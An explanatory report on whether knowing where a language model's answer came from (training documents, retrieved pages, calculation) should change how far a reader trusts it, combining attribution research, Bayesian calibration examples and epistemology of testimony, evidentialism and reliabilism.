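# Can knowing where a model's output came from tell us whether to believe it?

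## What does it mean to ask where a model's output came from?

The provenance of a claim is where it came from, meaning the documents, collections and steps that led to it. Archivists establish the provenance of a letter before historians rely on it, and newspaper readers check provenance less formally when they look at which agency filed a report. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made provenance hard to establish for much of what people read every day. A model answers questions on almost any subject using patterns learned from a very large body of text, and it keeps no record of which text led to which answer.

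People ask where a model's answer came from for different reasons. An author may want payment, a developer may want to find the training text behind an offensive reply, and a person named in that text may want it deleted. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) distinguishes using citations to check a claim from using them to give credit and to trace where information began. This report is about a reader who must decide how far to believe a model's answer. Whether knowing the answer's origin would help depends on what counts as its origin, which depends on how a model gets from text to an answer.

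### From training text to an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that uses them to give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Training sets the weights. In an example from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a model receives the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned" and at first completes it more or less at random. The training program compares this prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further using smaller, chosen collections, such as sample conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, so that the model responds to questions instead of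 merely continuing text.

Most companies don't publish the details of their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a legally required disclosure, names only broad kinds of source, such as publicly available data and data from partners. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training text of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens: 76.1 per cent ordinary web pages, 13.6 per cent academic PDFs, 6.9 per cent computer code, and only 0.04 per cent Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens follows, and more than half of its text is synthetic, meaning that software, often another language model, wrote or rewrote it. The synthetic text includes question-and-answer sets made from Reddit posts and Wikipedia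 articles. A fact from Wikipedia can therefore reach the model both in the article's original wording and in a machine's paraphrase.

This procedure keeps no record of which document changed which weight. Every document adjusts the same billions of numbers, and each adjustment is added to the earlier ones. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) point out in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that standard pretraining makes no provision for citing sources. Developers typically pack several documents into one training sequence, separated only by end markers, with no identifiers to show the model which document is which. Some information about sources is lost before training, when developers clean the data. Ettinger and colleagues removed 67 per cent of their web pages because they were exact copies of other pages. They then grouped the near-copies and kept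 only the most recently collected page from each group. If a hundred sites had reprinted an article with small changes, the surviving copy might not be the original.

A model could not store all of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can improve only by memorising. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for a model they mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or one five-hundredth of a bit per token. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites another study's lower estimates of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appears 100 times.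 Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise until they run out of room and then start to learn reusable patterns.

OpenAI goes further and writes that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data. That fairly describes the mechanism, but the same page describes removing duplicate text to reduce the risk of a model repeating it, so models can evidently reproduce some passages.

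When a model answers from memory, it computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Many chatbots can also search first, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A program finds web pages or other documents and adds their text to the question, and the model predicts an answer from both. In this case there is a list of pages, but the model still uses its weights to predict the answer, and nothing guarantees that the answer is based on those pages.

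Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested models separately on answering from memory and answering with search. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4 per cent right from memory and 83.8 per cent with search; Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6 and 73.2 per cent. The two tests used different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to what search adds. The memory test included only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in training. The models had therefore probably been trained on text containing the answer to each question, but they still often failed to produce it.

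### What "came from" can mean

Suppose someone asks a model for the diameter of the moon, and it correctly replies "3,475 kilometres". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses this exchange as its running example. A knowledgeable person could give several reasonable accounts of where the reply came from.

One answer is the training documents that made the model likely to produce that number, probably thousands of encyclopedia entries, school worksheets and astronomy sites. Another is a NASA fact sheet that lists the diameter. Someone who gives this second answer may not know or care whether the fact sheet was in the training data.

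A vaguer reply names the kind of collection, such as "an encyclopedia" or "some web page". This is more informative when the developer has sorted the text more finely. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and quality score, but not by format, so a pupil's blog post about the moon and an observatory's page can be in the same category.

If the chatbot searched before answering, the answer's origin in another sense is the page the search gave the model. It is also possible that the model had no stored diameter and instead produced the moon's radius, 1,737.4 kilometres, then doubled and rounded it. In that case, the immediate origin of "3,475" is arithmetic.

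*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to the mathematical questions, even when it was present elsewhere in the sample. Instead, they tended to show a method, in formulae or code. The sample covered only part of the pretraining text, so the percentages for facts may be too low, but the difference between factual and mathematical questions is hard to dismiss. Someone who looked for the source of a calculated answer might find only documents that show how to do that kind of calculation.

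A single output can also combine these origins. A chatbot might search for the radius, run a short program to double it and phrase the result in a form learned in pretraining. According to Silvello, an answer often comes from a process that spans several sources, including databases and software tools, rather than from a single retrieved passage.

### Contributing and supporting documents

Worledge and colleagues precisely defined two of these senses because researchers in separate fields were calling both of them "attribution". *Corroborative* attribution links an answer to a source that supports it. The test compares the content of the two, and can require the source to contain the exact string "3,475 kilometers", a paraphrase of it, or anything from which the answer logically follows. The source may be inside or outside the training data, and the same sources would corroborate the same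 answer from any other model.

*Contributive* attribution admits only training documents, and its test is counterfactual. Train the model again on the same text minus one document, put the question again, and see what changes. One version of the test measures the change in loss, a number that rises as the model gives the original answer a lower probability:

contribution of a document = loss without it − loss with it

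Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. If removing one astronomy page from the training data cut the probability of "3,475 kilometres" from 0.90 to 0.60, the loss would rise from 0.11 to 0.51, a contribution of about 0.4. The model would probably still give the same answer. Worledge and colleagues therefore propose another version, based on the meaning of the new answer. The page counts as contributive if the retrained model replies "At least 3,000 kilometers", because that doesn't imply the original figure, but not if it replies "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length in other units.

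A **contributing document** is a training document that made the model more likely to give a certain answer, whatever the document says. A **supporting document** states or implies the answer, whether or not the model learned from it. Many documents are both. But a fact sheet that NASA published after training ended supports the answer but cannot have contributed to it. A table of Jupiter's moons might contribute by making the model more likely to reply with a number followed by "kilometres", though it doesn't support any claim about our own moon. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for tracing training data sometimes flag documents irrelevant to the question.

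Neither definition requires the answer or the document to be true. If the model had swapped two digits and answered "3,745 kilometres", a web page with the same error would be a supporting document for the wrong answer, and quite possibly a contributing one.

The counterfactual test also gives odd results for well-known facts. If ten thousand pages give the moon's diameter, removing any one of them barely changes the model's answer, so every page scores close to zero even though the pages together account for the answer. Worledge and colleagues doubt that a single source will always have a noticeable effect in very large training sets, and suggest looking at groups of documents.

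In practice, people can easily confuse one sense with another. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the 3.2 billion training documents of an Olmo model for word-for-word matches with its answers. In one example, a phrase linking Seattle's Space Needle to the 1962 World Fair appears verbatim in the training text. A user could easily assume that the matching page caused the model to write the sentence, or that it proves the sentence true. Liu and colleagues warn against both readings, because the match shows only that the same words occur in both places. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) also distinguishes data that influenced a model from facts that support an answer, and proposes a form of training meant to bring the two together.

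### Confidence that matches accuracy

The usual standard for whether any of this helps a reader is calibrated trust, or confidence that matches accuracy: of the claims a person holds at 80 per cent, about 80 in 100 are true. If a model gives 100 answers and 80 are true, a reader who is certain of them all believes 20 falsehoods, and one who rejects them all dismisses 80 truths. The Brier score, a standard measure, shows how far each reader falls short. It is the average squared difference between the reader's confidence in each answer and its truth, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, so a perfect score is zero.

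| How the reader treats the 100 answers | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100% | 0.20 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0.80 |
| Stays undecided about everything | 50% | 0.25 |
| Applies the model's overall accuracy | 80% | 0.16 |
| Sorts the answers by origin | 96% for one half, 64% for the other | 0.13 |

The last row assumes that the answers fall into two groups of 50 with different origins, and that 48 are true in one group and 32 in the other. A reader who gives every answer an 80 per cent chance of being true is calibrated but cannot tell the true answers from the false ones. Knowing each answer's origin lets the reader partly separate them.

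Models differ too much for a blanket policy of believing or distrusting whatever they say. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, tests models on hard factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. Anyone who believed every full answer it gave would be wrong roughly one time in four. Gemini 4 Argon answers wrongly in only 4 per cent of the cases where it fails to give a correct answer, so it makes at most 4 errors per hundred questions. Distrusting everything it says would mean rejecting far more correct answers than wrong ones, unless it declined nearly every question.

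The question is whether learning an answer's origin moves a reader's confidence closer to the truth, and by how much. (Labels that show whether a person or a machine wrote a text serve a different purpose.) In the table, knowing the origin modestly improves the reader's score, from 0.16 to 0.13, but only because the two origins differ in accuracy. If 40 answers in each group of 50 were true, knowing the origin would not improve the score. A reader who still believed one origin was more accurate, and gave the two groups 96 and 64 per cent confidence, would score 0.19, worse than the 0.16 they would score without considering the origin.

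## When is the origin of a claim evidence about its truth?

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin alone. The chemist August Kekulé recalled thinking of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. Later experiments confirmed the ring, so anyone who dismissed it because it came from a dream would have been wrong. People make the same mistake when they accept a remark about economics because Einstein made it.

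People judge claims by their origin every day, and they are usually right to. A patient gives a cardiologist's opinion of a chest pain more weight than a taxi driver's. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that most of what people believe comes from the word of others, and examines the habit of discounting what others say because they are biased. For example, a buyer might discount a car dealer's assurance that a car has never been in an accident. The assurance may be true, but it is weak evidence because the dealer would probably say the same about a car that had been in one. If the dealer volunteered that the car had been in an accident, the buyer could readily believe it, since dealers have no reason to invent one.

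### Learning why one holds a belief

People often belittle an opinion by explaining where it came from, as in "You just believe that because your parents did", but such an explanation can also defend a belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with an example of this. He imagines believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. This memory is both the cause of his belief and his grounds for it.

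Suppose he then realises that Owen is another friend's child. He has lost his reason for thinking that Tom's baby is a boy but hasn't gained any reason to think it's a girl, so he is back to roughly even odds. But if he also remembers Tom calling the baby "he", he can still believe that the baby is a boy.

Learning what caused a belief should weaken it when the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and when the believer has little else to go on. The word "just" in "you just believe that because..." asserts the second condition, and people often use it without checking. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, accepted a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is. He noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, and suspected that he would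 have too if he had gone there. This is uncomfortable to learn, but Cohen had also heard arguments for the distinction and could weigh them again. His strongest reason for doubt should have been that able people had considered the same question and reached the opposite view, which he could have known without a theory of where his own opinion came from.

It is especially hard to show that a language model made a claim just because of one poor source. If a model gave a date only because one forum post contained it, a reader who learned this should go back to what they believed about the date before asking. But thousands of documents usually contribute to an answer, and finding a poor one among them doesn't show that the others were poor.

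### How far an origin should move confidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Confidence of 80 per cent is odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The rule is:

odds after learning the origin = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that the claim has a certain origin.

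Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are true, and 60 per cent of the true answers and 20 per cent of the false ones come from an encyclopedia. The likelihood ratio for an encyclopedia origin is 60 divided by 20, which is 3. A reader who starts with odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is true, and learns that it came from the encyclopedia, should move to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. Of the 52 answers from the encyclopedia, 48 are true and 4 are false, which also gives 92 per cent.

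| What the reader learns about the answer | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It came from the encyclopedia | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| It did not come from the encyclopedia | 1/2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| It has an origin equally common among true and false answers | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

People easily overlook the middle row. If an encyclopedia origin makes an answer more likely to be true, the lack of one must make it less likely. Here, the 48 answers without one include 16 of the 20 false ones. A reader who raises their confidence when an answer has such an origin, but never lowers it otherwise, will be overconfident on average.

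The last row shows that a source's good reputation may not be evidence that a model's answer is true. An encyclopedia could supply 60 per cent of a model's true answers and still have a ratio of 1, if it also supplied 60 per cent of the false ones. This could happen if the model garbled what it had learned from the encyclopedia as often as what it had learned elsewhere. The ratio depends on how often the model's answers are true when they come from the encyclopedia, so the encyclopedia's own accuracy isn't enough to determine it.

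In these terms, someone who rejects a claim outright because of its origin is using a ratio of zero, as though no true claim ever had that origin. The ratio for Kekulé's dream was probably near 1, so learning about the dream should have left chemists about as confident as the chemical evidence had already made them.

The right ratio also depends on what the reader already knows. A reader might start at 80 per cent because the question is the kind that encyclopedias cover. Multiplying the odds by 3 on learning that the answer came from an encyclopedia would then count part of that evidence twice.

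### What the reader has to know

A reader can do this calculation only if they know both the origin and roughly how it relates to accuracy. Evidentialism, which Feldman and Conee (1985) introduced under that name, sets a similar requirement for every justified belief. It holds that an attitude towards a claim (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) is justified for a person at a given time if it fits the evidence they have at that time. For example, nobody has evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is odd or even, so everyone should suspend judgement on it. Anyone who has tasted sugar should disbelieve that it is sour.

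Evidentialists judge whether a person's belief is justified by the evidence that the person has. Suppose two readers with the same background knowledge get the same answer in the same words, one from a model that learned it from a medical textbook and the other from a model that learned it from a joke. If neither reader knows where the model learned the answer, an evidentialist holds that they are equally justified in believing it. Reliabilists can disagree, because they judge a belief by whether the process behind it mostly yields true beliefs.

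Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, argue for this emphasis on the believer's own mind with pairs of cases, and some of them apply closely to provenance. Smith has excellent reasons to believe that his colleague Jones owns a Ford, and infers that someone in the office owns one. Jones is in fact only pretending. While Smith has no idea of this, his beliefs are justified. Once he has ample reason to think that Jones is pretending, they aren't, although nothing about Jones or the car has changed. (Someone else in the office does own a Ford, so Smith's second belief is true throughout.)

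If a novice and an expert birdwatcher get an equally good look at a woodpecker, only the expert is justified in believing that it is a woodpecker, because only the expert knows what woodpeckers look like. Similarly, telling readers where an answer came from can fail to help them if they know nothing about the source. A historian of medicine who learns that a figure came from a particular nineteenth-century almanac may know how far to trust it. Most people don't know the almanac, so learning its name should not change how confident they are in the figure.

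A reader who learns an answer's origin needs ordinary information about how often answers of that origin are right, but doesn't need evidence about what counts as good evidence. If readers needed that too, few people would be justified in believing anything. The philosopher William Alston pressed a version of this point, and Feldman and Conee agree that such a requirement would be implausible. The expert birdwatcher needs only ordinary information about woodpeckers, not a theory of justification. Feldman and Conee leave open whether people need even this kind of linking information for very simple inferences, such as from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". The step from "this came from an almanac" to "this is probably true" is much less simple, so a reader does need linking information there.

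### Whether a hearer may trust by default

Perhaps readers don't need all this and can simply believe what a source tells them. Philosophers use the word testimony for any case of coming to believe something because a source says so. They have disagreed for centuries about whether the hearer needs positive reasons to trust the speaker. People rely on testimony for a great deal of what they believe. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote a 1992 book on the subject, pointed out that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood.

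The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the permissive answer as a default rule. Under normal conditions, a hearer may properly accept what a speaker asserts unless the hearer has a special reason to object. For example, a driver who asks a stranger for the nearest petrol station and is told to turn right at the next corner may do so, unless the driver has heard that the station closed earlier in the year. The driver has no duty to look for reasons to object, and usually could do little to check the stranger's honesty or competence.

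David Hume thought that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts, and that they should trust witnesses less where reports have been less reliable. Thomas Reid, his contemporary, replied that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. He argued that children would learn almost nothing if they had to verify their teachers first.

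Coady raised an objection to Hume that is hard to answer. No one has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of reports against the facts. What Hume calls experience is mostly other people's experience, which we know about through testimony, so he assumes the trust he sets out to justify. Elizabeth Fricker defends a narrower version of Hume's position, in which a hearer need not justify relying on testimony as a whole but must assess the particular speaker, watching for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

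Defenders of the default rule can also appeal to its success. People act on what they hear, so if strangers' directions were mostly wrong, drivers would keep getting lost and stop asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument assumes people could manage with less information or by believing more cautiously. If they couldn't, they might keep accepting testimony even if it were wrong much more often.

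The rule is most plausible for simple exchanges about easily known matters, such as the time, the weather or a sports score, when the speaker has little motive to deceive. Asking a language model to name a capital city fits this description. But a stranger asked for directions will generally admit to not knowing the area, whereas a model may answer an obscure question as fluently as an easy one. The rule also belongs to a practice in which people hold one another responsible. A person who gives false directions ought to apologise or offer an excuse, and most people want to avoid having to. Reid's claim about natural honesty concerned human beings, so applying it to models would need separate evidence. Fricker's advice is no easier to follow with a model, because a reader has no facial expression or hesitation to observe.

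A reader who knows the error rates published by Artificial Analysis and others already has a special reason not to accept answers to hard factual questions outright. The default rule and Hume's principle then give that reader much the same advice, which is to look for positive reasons to believe an answer. Its origin might be one. The dispute matters more for someone who has never heard that chatbots make mistakes. Reid's side could excuse that person for believing a wrong answer, but neither side would expect the excuse to make the person's beliefs more accurate. A milder version of the rule, on which an assertion gives the hearer *some* reason to believe it, suits models better because it allows confidence between zero and certainty.

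### Claims that a reader can check

The origin of a claim matters much less once a reader can test the claim directly. In another of Feldman and Conee's cases, Bob and Ray are in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, reading in yesterday's newspaper that today will be very warm. Both believe it. Then Bob goes outside and feels the heat, and his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. If someone now told them that the newspaper's forecasts were poor, only Ray would have a reason to doubt that the day is warm.

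In mathematics this can happen even with a claim that hardly anyone would have believed on its author's word. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, announced in an informal post on the social network X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this famous algebra problem since 1939. Alpöge had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

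The conjecture concerns maps that turn each point into another point using polynomials, which are sums of products of the coordinates. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point. Where it isn't zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning that points close together go to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible as a whole, so that no two points ever go to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), writes out a three-dimensional map for which this fails. With coordinates x, y and z, its three outputs are:

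- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, which is tedious to compute by hand but immediate with algebra software. The rest is arithmetic. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term is zero, and the outputs are (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The first output is therefore −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map sends two different points to the same output, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, while the two-dimensional case remains open.

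Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao calculates that for a polynomial map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. Before checking, a reader had reason to ask who had made the announcement and how. After the check, the answers hardly matter, because if it leaves the reader at odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the claim, even an unfavourable origin with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 only lowers confidence from 99.99 to 99.97 per cent.

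A model of the same family made a false claim in the same episode. Within about a day of the announcement, John D. Cook, a mathematician and blogger, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true or false. As he recounts in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), Claude objected to the question and replied that no counterexample had been found. Knowing only that a claim about the conjecture came from an AI model would not have helped anyone tell whether it was true. Knowing the age of the model's training data would have been more useful. Even reputable text written before 20 July 2026 would have described the conjecture as open, and the wrong answer almost certainly came from such text.

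A reader who has never studied derivatives can confirm the arithmetic but not the determinant, and has to rely on other people for that. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Provenance matters again for readers who depend on these confirmations. They need to know about the verification, though they can still ignore how Alpöge found the map.

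### Claims that a reader cannot check

People ask models many things that no reader can check in this way. The limit printed on British paracetamol packets is 4 grams in 24 hours for adults. If a model gave the limit as 6 grams, the sentence would look just as plausible. A reader could not find the error by thinking about it, and testing the figure on oneself would be dangerous. Thinking also would not reveal a wrong year for a battle or a wrong population for a town in 1850.

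A reader can check the dose in the leaflet that comes with the tablets. This differs from what Bob did when he stepped outside, because the reader now relies on the leaflet instead of the model. The leaflet's origin makes it a better source. Manufacturers write leaflets and regulators approve them, and a wrong maximum dose would seldom get through that process. In terms of Bayes' rule, a leaflet is far more likely to give 4 grams if that is the correct limit than if it isn't.

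Origin matters most for claims that the reader can't test and has little other evidence about. When the reader can partly test a claim, its origin matters less as other evidence accumulates. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary tells an acquaintance that Joan is in Arkansas, and the acquaintance later receives a postcard that Joan sent from there. The acquaintance's belief began with Mary's word but now depends on it far less.

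### Beliefs that outlast their sources

If provenance matters so much for facts that people cannot check, it is a problem that people often forget where they learned them. Most adults know the boiling point of water and the capital of Australia, but very few could say where they learned either. Gilbert Harman argued in his 1986 book *Change in View* that people rarely keep track of their original reasons for a belief. If a belief needed its original evidence to stay justified, people would have to give up much of what they know.

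Alvin Goldman turned this into an objection to evidentialism in his 1999 article "Internalism Exposed". In his example, Sally reads in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Her belief still seems justified, yet the evidence that justified it is no longer in her mind.

Feldman and Conee offer evidentialists more than one reply. Sally's recollection may be vivid and come with a feeling of confidence, both of which are evidence she has now. She has probably also heard many times that vegetables are healthy, and she has reason to think her memory is generally accurate about such things. They doubt that her belief would be justified if she had no such supporting information and no reason to trust her memory. *Is forgotten evidence a problem for evidentialism?* (McCain 2015) also concludes that the critics are mistaken.

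Goldman then changed the story so that Sally read about broccoli in the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid he took to be unreliable, and again forgot the source. He held that her belief is now unjustified, whatever she thinks of her memory. Feldman and Conee agree that she doesn't *know* that broccoli is healthy, because her belief is true only by luck, but they think it is justified. When she read the article, she had a defeater, a reason not to rely on the support she would otherwise have had. Forgetting the source removed this defeater. If she knows she is normally careful about her sources, she now has good reason to trust the beliefs she has kept.

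Many philosophers find this hard to accept. *Epistemological Problems of Memory* (Frise, 2023) collects their objections, including Thomas Senor's complaint that a belief should not become justified merely because someone has retained it, and Alexander Jackson's summary, "garbage in, garbage out". Senor also argues that if forgetting good evidence doesn't make a belief less justified, forgetting a reason for doubt shouldn't make it more justified. Jennifer Lackey denies that the two kinds of forgetting must affect justification in the same way.

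In Feldman and Conee's best argument, Sally learned about broccoli from a tabloid and about peas from the *New York Times*, but has forgotten both sources. It would be unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other, since she can't tell which came from the better source. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten of her beliefs about food came from newspapers that are right 95 per cent of the time, and the rest from tabloids that are right half the time. She should then be about 90 per cent confident in each belief. If she later found the two cuttings, her confidence should rise to 95 per cent for peas and fall to 50 per cent for broccoli. Goldman could agree with all of this. He and his opponents disagree about what to call her broccoli belief before she finds the cuttings, but not about what she should do afterwards.

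### Whether a model is like Sally

A model that answers from memory resembles Sally in retaining claims without their sources. It would be easy to conclude that its answers deserve the same trust as her beliefs about vegetables. But Sally read her newspapers as a person who knew what they were, and could decide then whether to believe them. Forgetting came later. Developers usually strip out such information before training, as Khalifa and colleagues pointed out, and although they filter web pages for quality, they don't go through them claim by claim. (The idea that human memory is a faithful archive, and so quite unlike a model's, doesn't hold up either. According to Frise, the prevailing view is that people normally construct new content when they remember, though not generally at the cost of truth.)

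More importantly, we are asking what the reader of a model's answer should believe, and that reader is like a friend who asks Sally whether broccoli is healthy. The friend has only Sally's words and can't use her vivid recollection. Epistemic conservatism, the view that having a belief gives a person some reason to keep it, can't help a friend who has no opinion yet. The friend can use general knowledge about vegetables and whatever they know about how often Sally is right on such subjects. The reader's equivalent of Sally's track record is the model's measured accuracy on similar questions.

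After a few weeks, though, the reader may well be in Sally's position. People remember a claim but forget that it came from a chatbot, and then trust it as much as they trust their memory in general. If Sally began to get half of her beliefs about food from a chatbot that was right 75 per cent of the time, and the other half from her good newspapers, she should be 85 per cent confident in each. She could not detect the change from the memories themselves.

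## Is a reliable model enough if nobody knows its sources?

People rely on many things without knowing where they came from. Most drivers don't know who calibrated their fuel gauge, but they believe it when it shows half a tank, and it is nearly always right. Similarly, if a language model's answers are true often enough, perhaps a reader can believe them without knowing anything about the text they came from.

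### Justification without reasons

Process reliabilism is the philosophical theory that most directly supports the view that a reliable model is enough. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. A process is reliable if it would yield mostly true beliefs in the situations people typically meet. Seeing and remembering are reliable, but guesswork and wishful thinking aren't.

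Goldman set out the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), after arguing that other accounts went wrong by ignoring what causes a belief. In one of his examples, Humperdink studies logic with Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches him that any statement joining at least 40 different claims with "or" is very probably true, and Humperdink believes one such statement because of this rule. One of its claims is "I exist", so the statement cannot be false when Humperdink believes it, but he hasn't noticed this. His belief is still unjustified, because a bad rule produced it.

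Goldman also does not assume that people with justified beliefs can say what justifies them. Something must make the belief justified, but the believer need not have it as an argument or a reason. If 95 per cent of a model's answers are true, a reader who believes them could be justified without being able to name one training document. An evidentialist would ask what evidence the reader has about the model. Hila (2025) similarly distinguishes between justification as a standard of rationality and the reliable transmission of knowledge for people who learn from language models.

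The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that anyone has such a power. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the US president is in New York. Many people think it would be irrational for him to keep believing this. Someone who believed a chatbot without any idea of its accuracy would be in much the same position. But even if the objection succeeds, that person only needs to learn how often the chatbot is right, which they could learn from test results without knowing anything about its sources.

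Another worry is that a model may not believe its own answers. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) responds to this kind of worry with a well-known case. A creationist teaches evolution well because that is her job, though she privately believes none of it, and her pupils can still learn about evolution from her. Lackey concludes that the reliability of what speakers say matters, regardless of what they believe. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) agrees that the pupils should rely on the teacher's lessons, but doubts that she is trustworthy, since a pupil who discovered what she believes might well feel betrayed.

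The teacher's lessons are reliable because they follow a syllabus that reflects what biologists have found. Her pupils can benefit without knowing this, but anyone who wanted to predict when she would stop being reliable would need to know it. If a pupil asked her after class how old she personally thinks the Earth is, the syllabus would no longer guide her reply.

### One answer, many processes

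Reliabilists need to say which process has to be reliable, and this is hard to do. Conee and Feldman (1998), who also defend evidentialism, illustrate the problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* with the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree outside. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it makes no sense to ask how often they lead to true beliefs. Only a repeatable type of process can have a success rate, and these events belong to countless types. Smith was using her eyes, which is fairly reliable. She was identifying a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable still. She was also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window pane, and people usually do badly at identifying trees behind solid obstructions.

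A model's answers raise the same problem. Suppose a reader asks a model when a little-known nineteenth-century surgeon was born, and believes the answer. The figures below are invented, and "rare people" means people who appear in few documents.

| Type of answer | Answers | True | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| Medical answers | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Answers about rare people | 100 | 40 | 40% |
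| Medical answers about rare people | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Medical answers about rare people, with a biographical dictionary among the contributing documents | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Medical answers about rare people, with no such dictionary among them | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The answer giving the surgeon's date of birth belongs to all of the first four types and one of the last two. If a belief is justified only when the process behind it is right at least 80 per cent of the time, the reader is justified in believing the date if we class it as a medical answer, but not if we class it as an answer about a rarely mentioned person.

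Conee and Feldman insist that reliabilists choose the type by a general principle. Otherwise they could decide whether a belief seems justified and then pick a type with a suitable success rate. This would be like explaining who wins horse races by saying the winner is always "the suitable type" of horse. Everyday categories are too broad to supply the principle. A quick glance is enough to tell someone there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Conee and Feldman also reject a reliabilist who names the two types "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", since this is evidentialism under another name, and they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

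Provenance gives a reliabilist a reason to prefer some process types to others. Reliabilists judge beliefs by their causes, and the causes of a model's answer include the documents that contributed to it but not the day of the week on which someone asked. So a reliabilist can treat an answer learned from a medical textbook differently from the same words learned from a joke.

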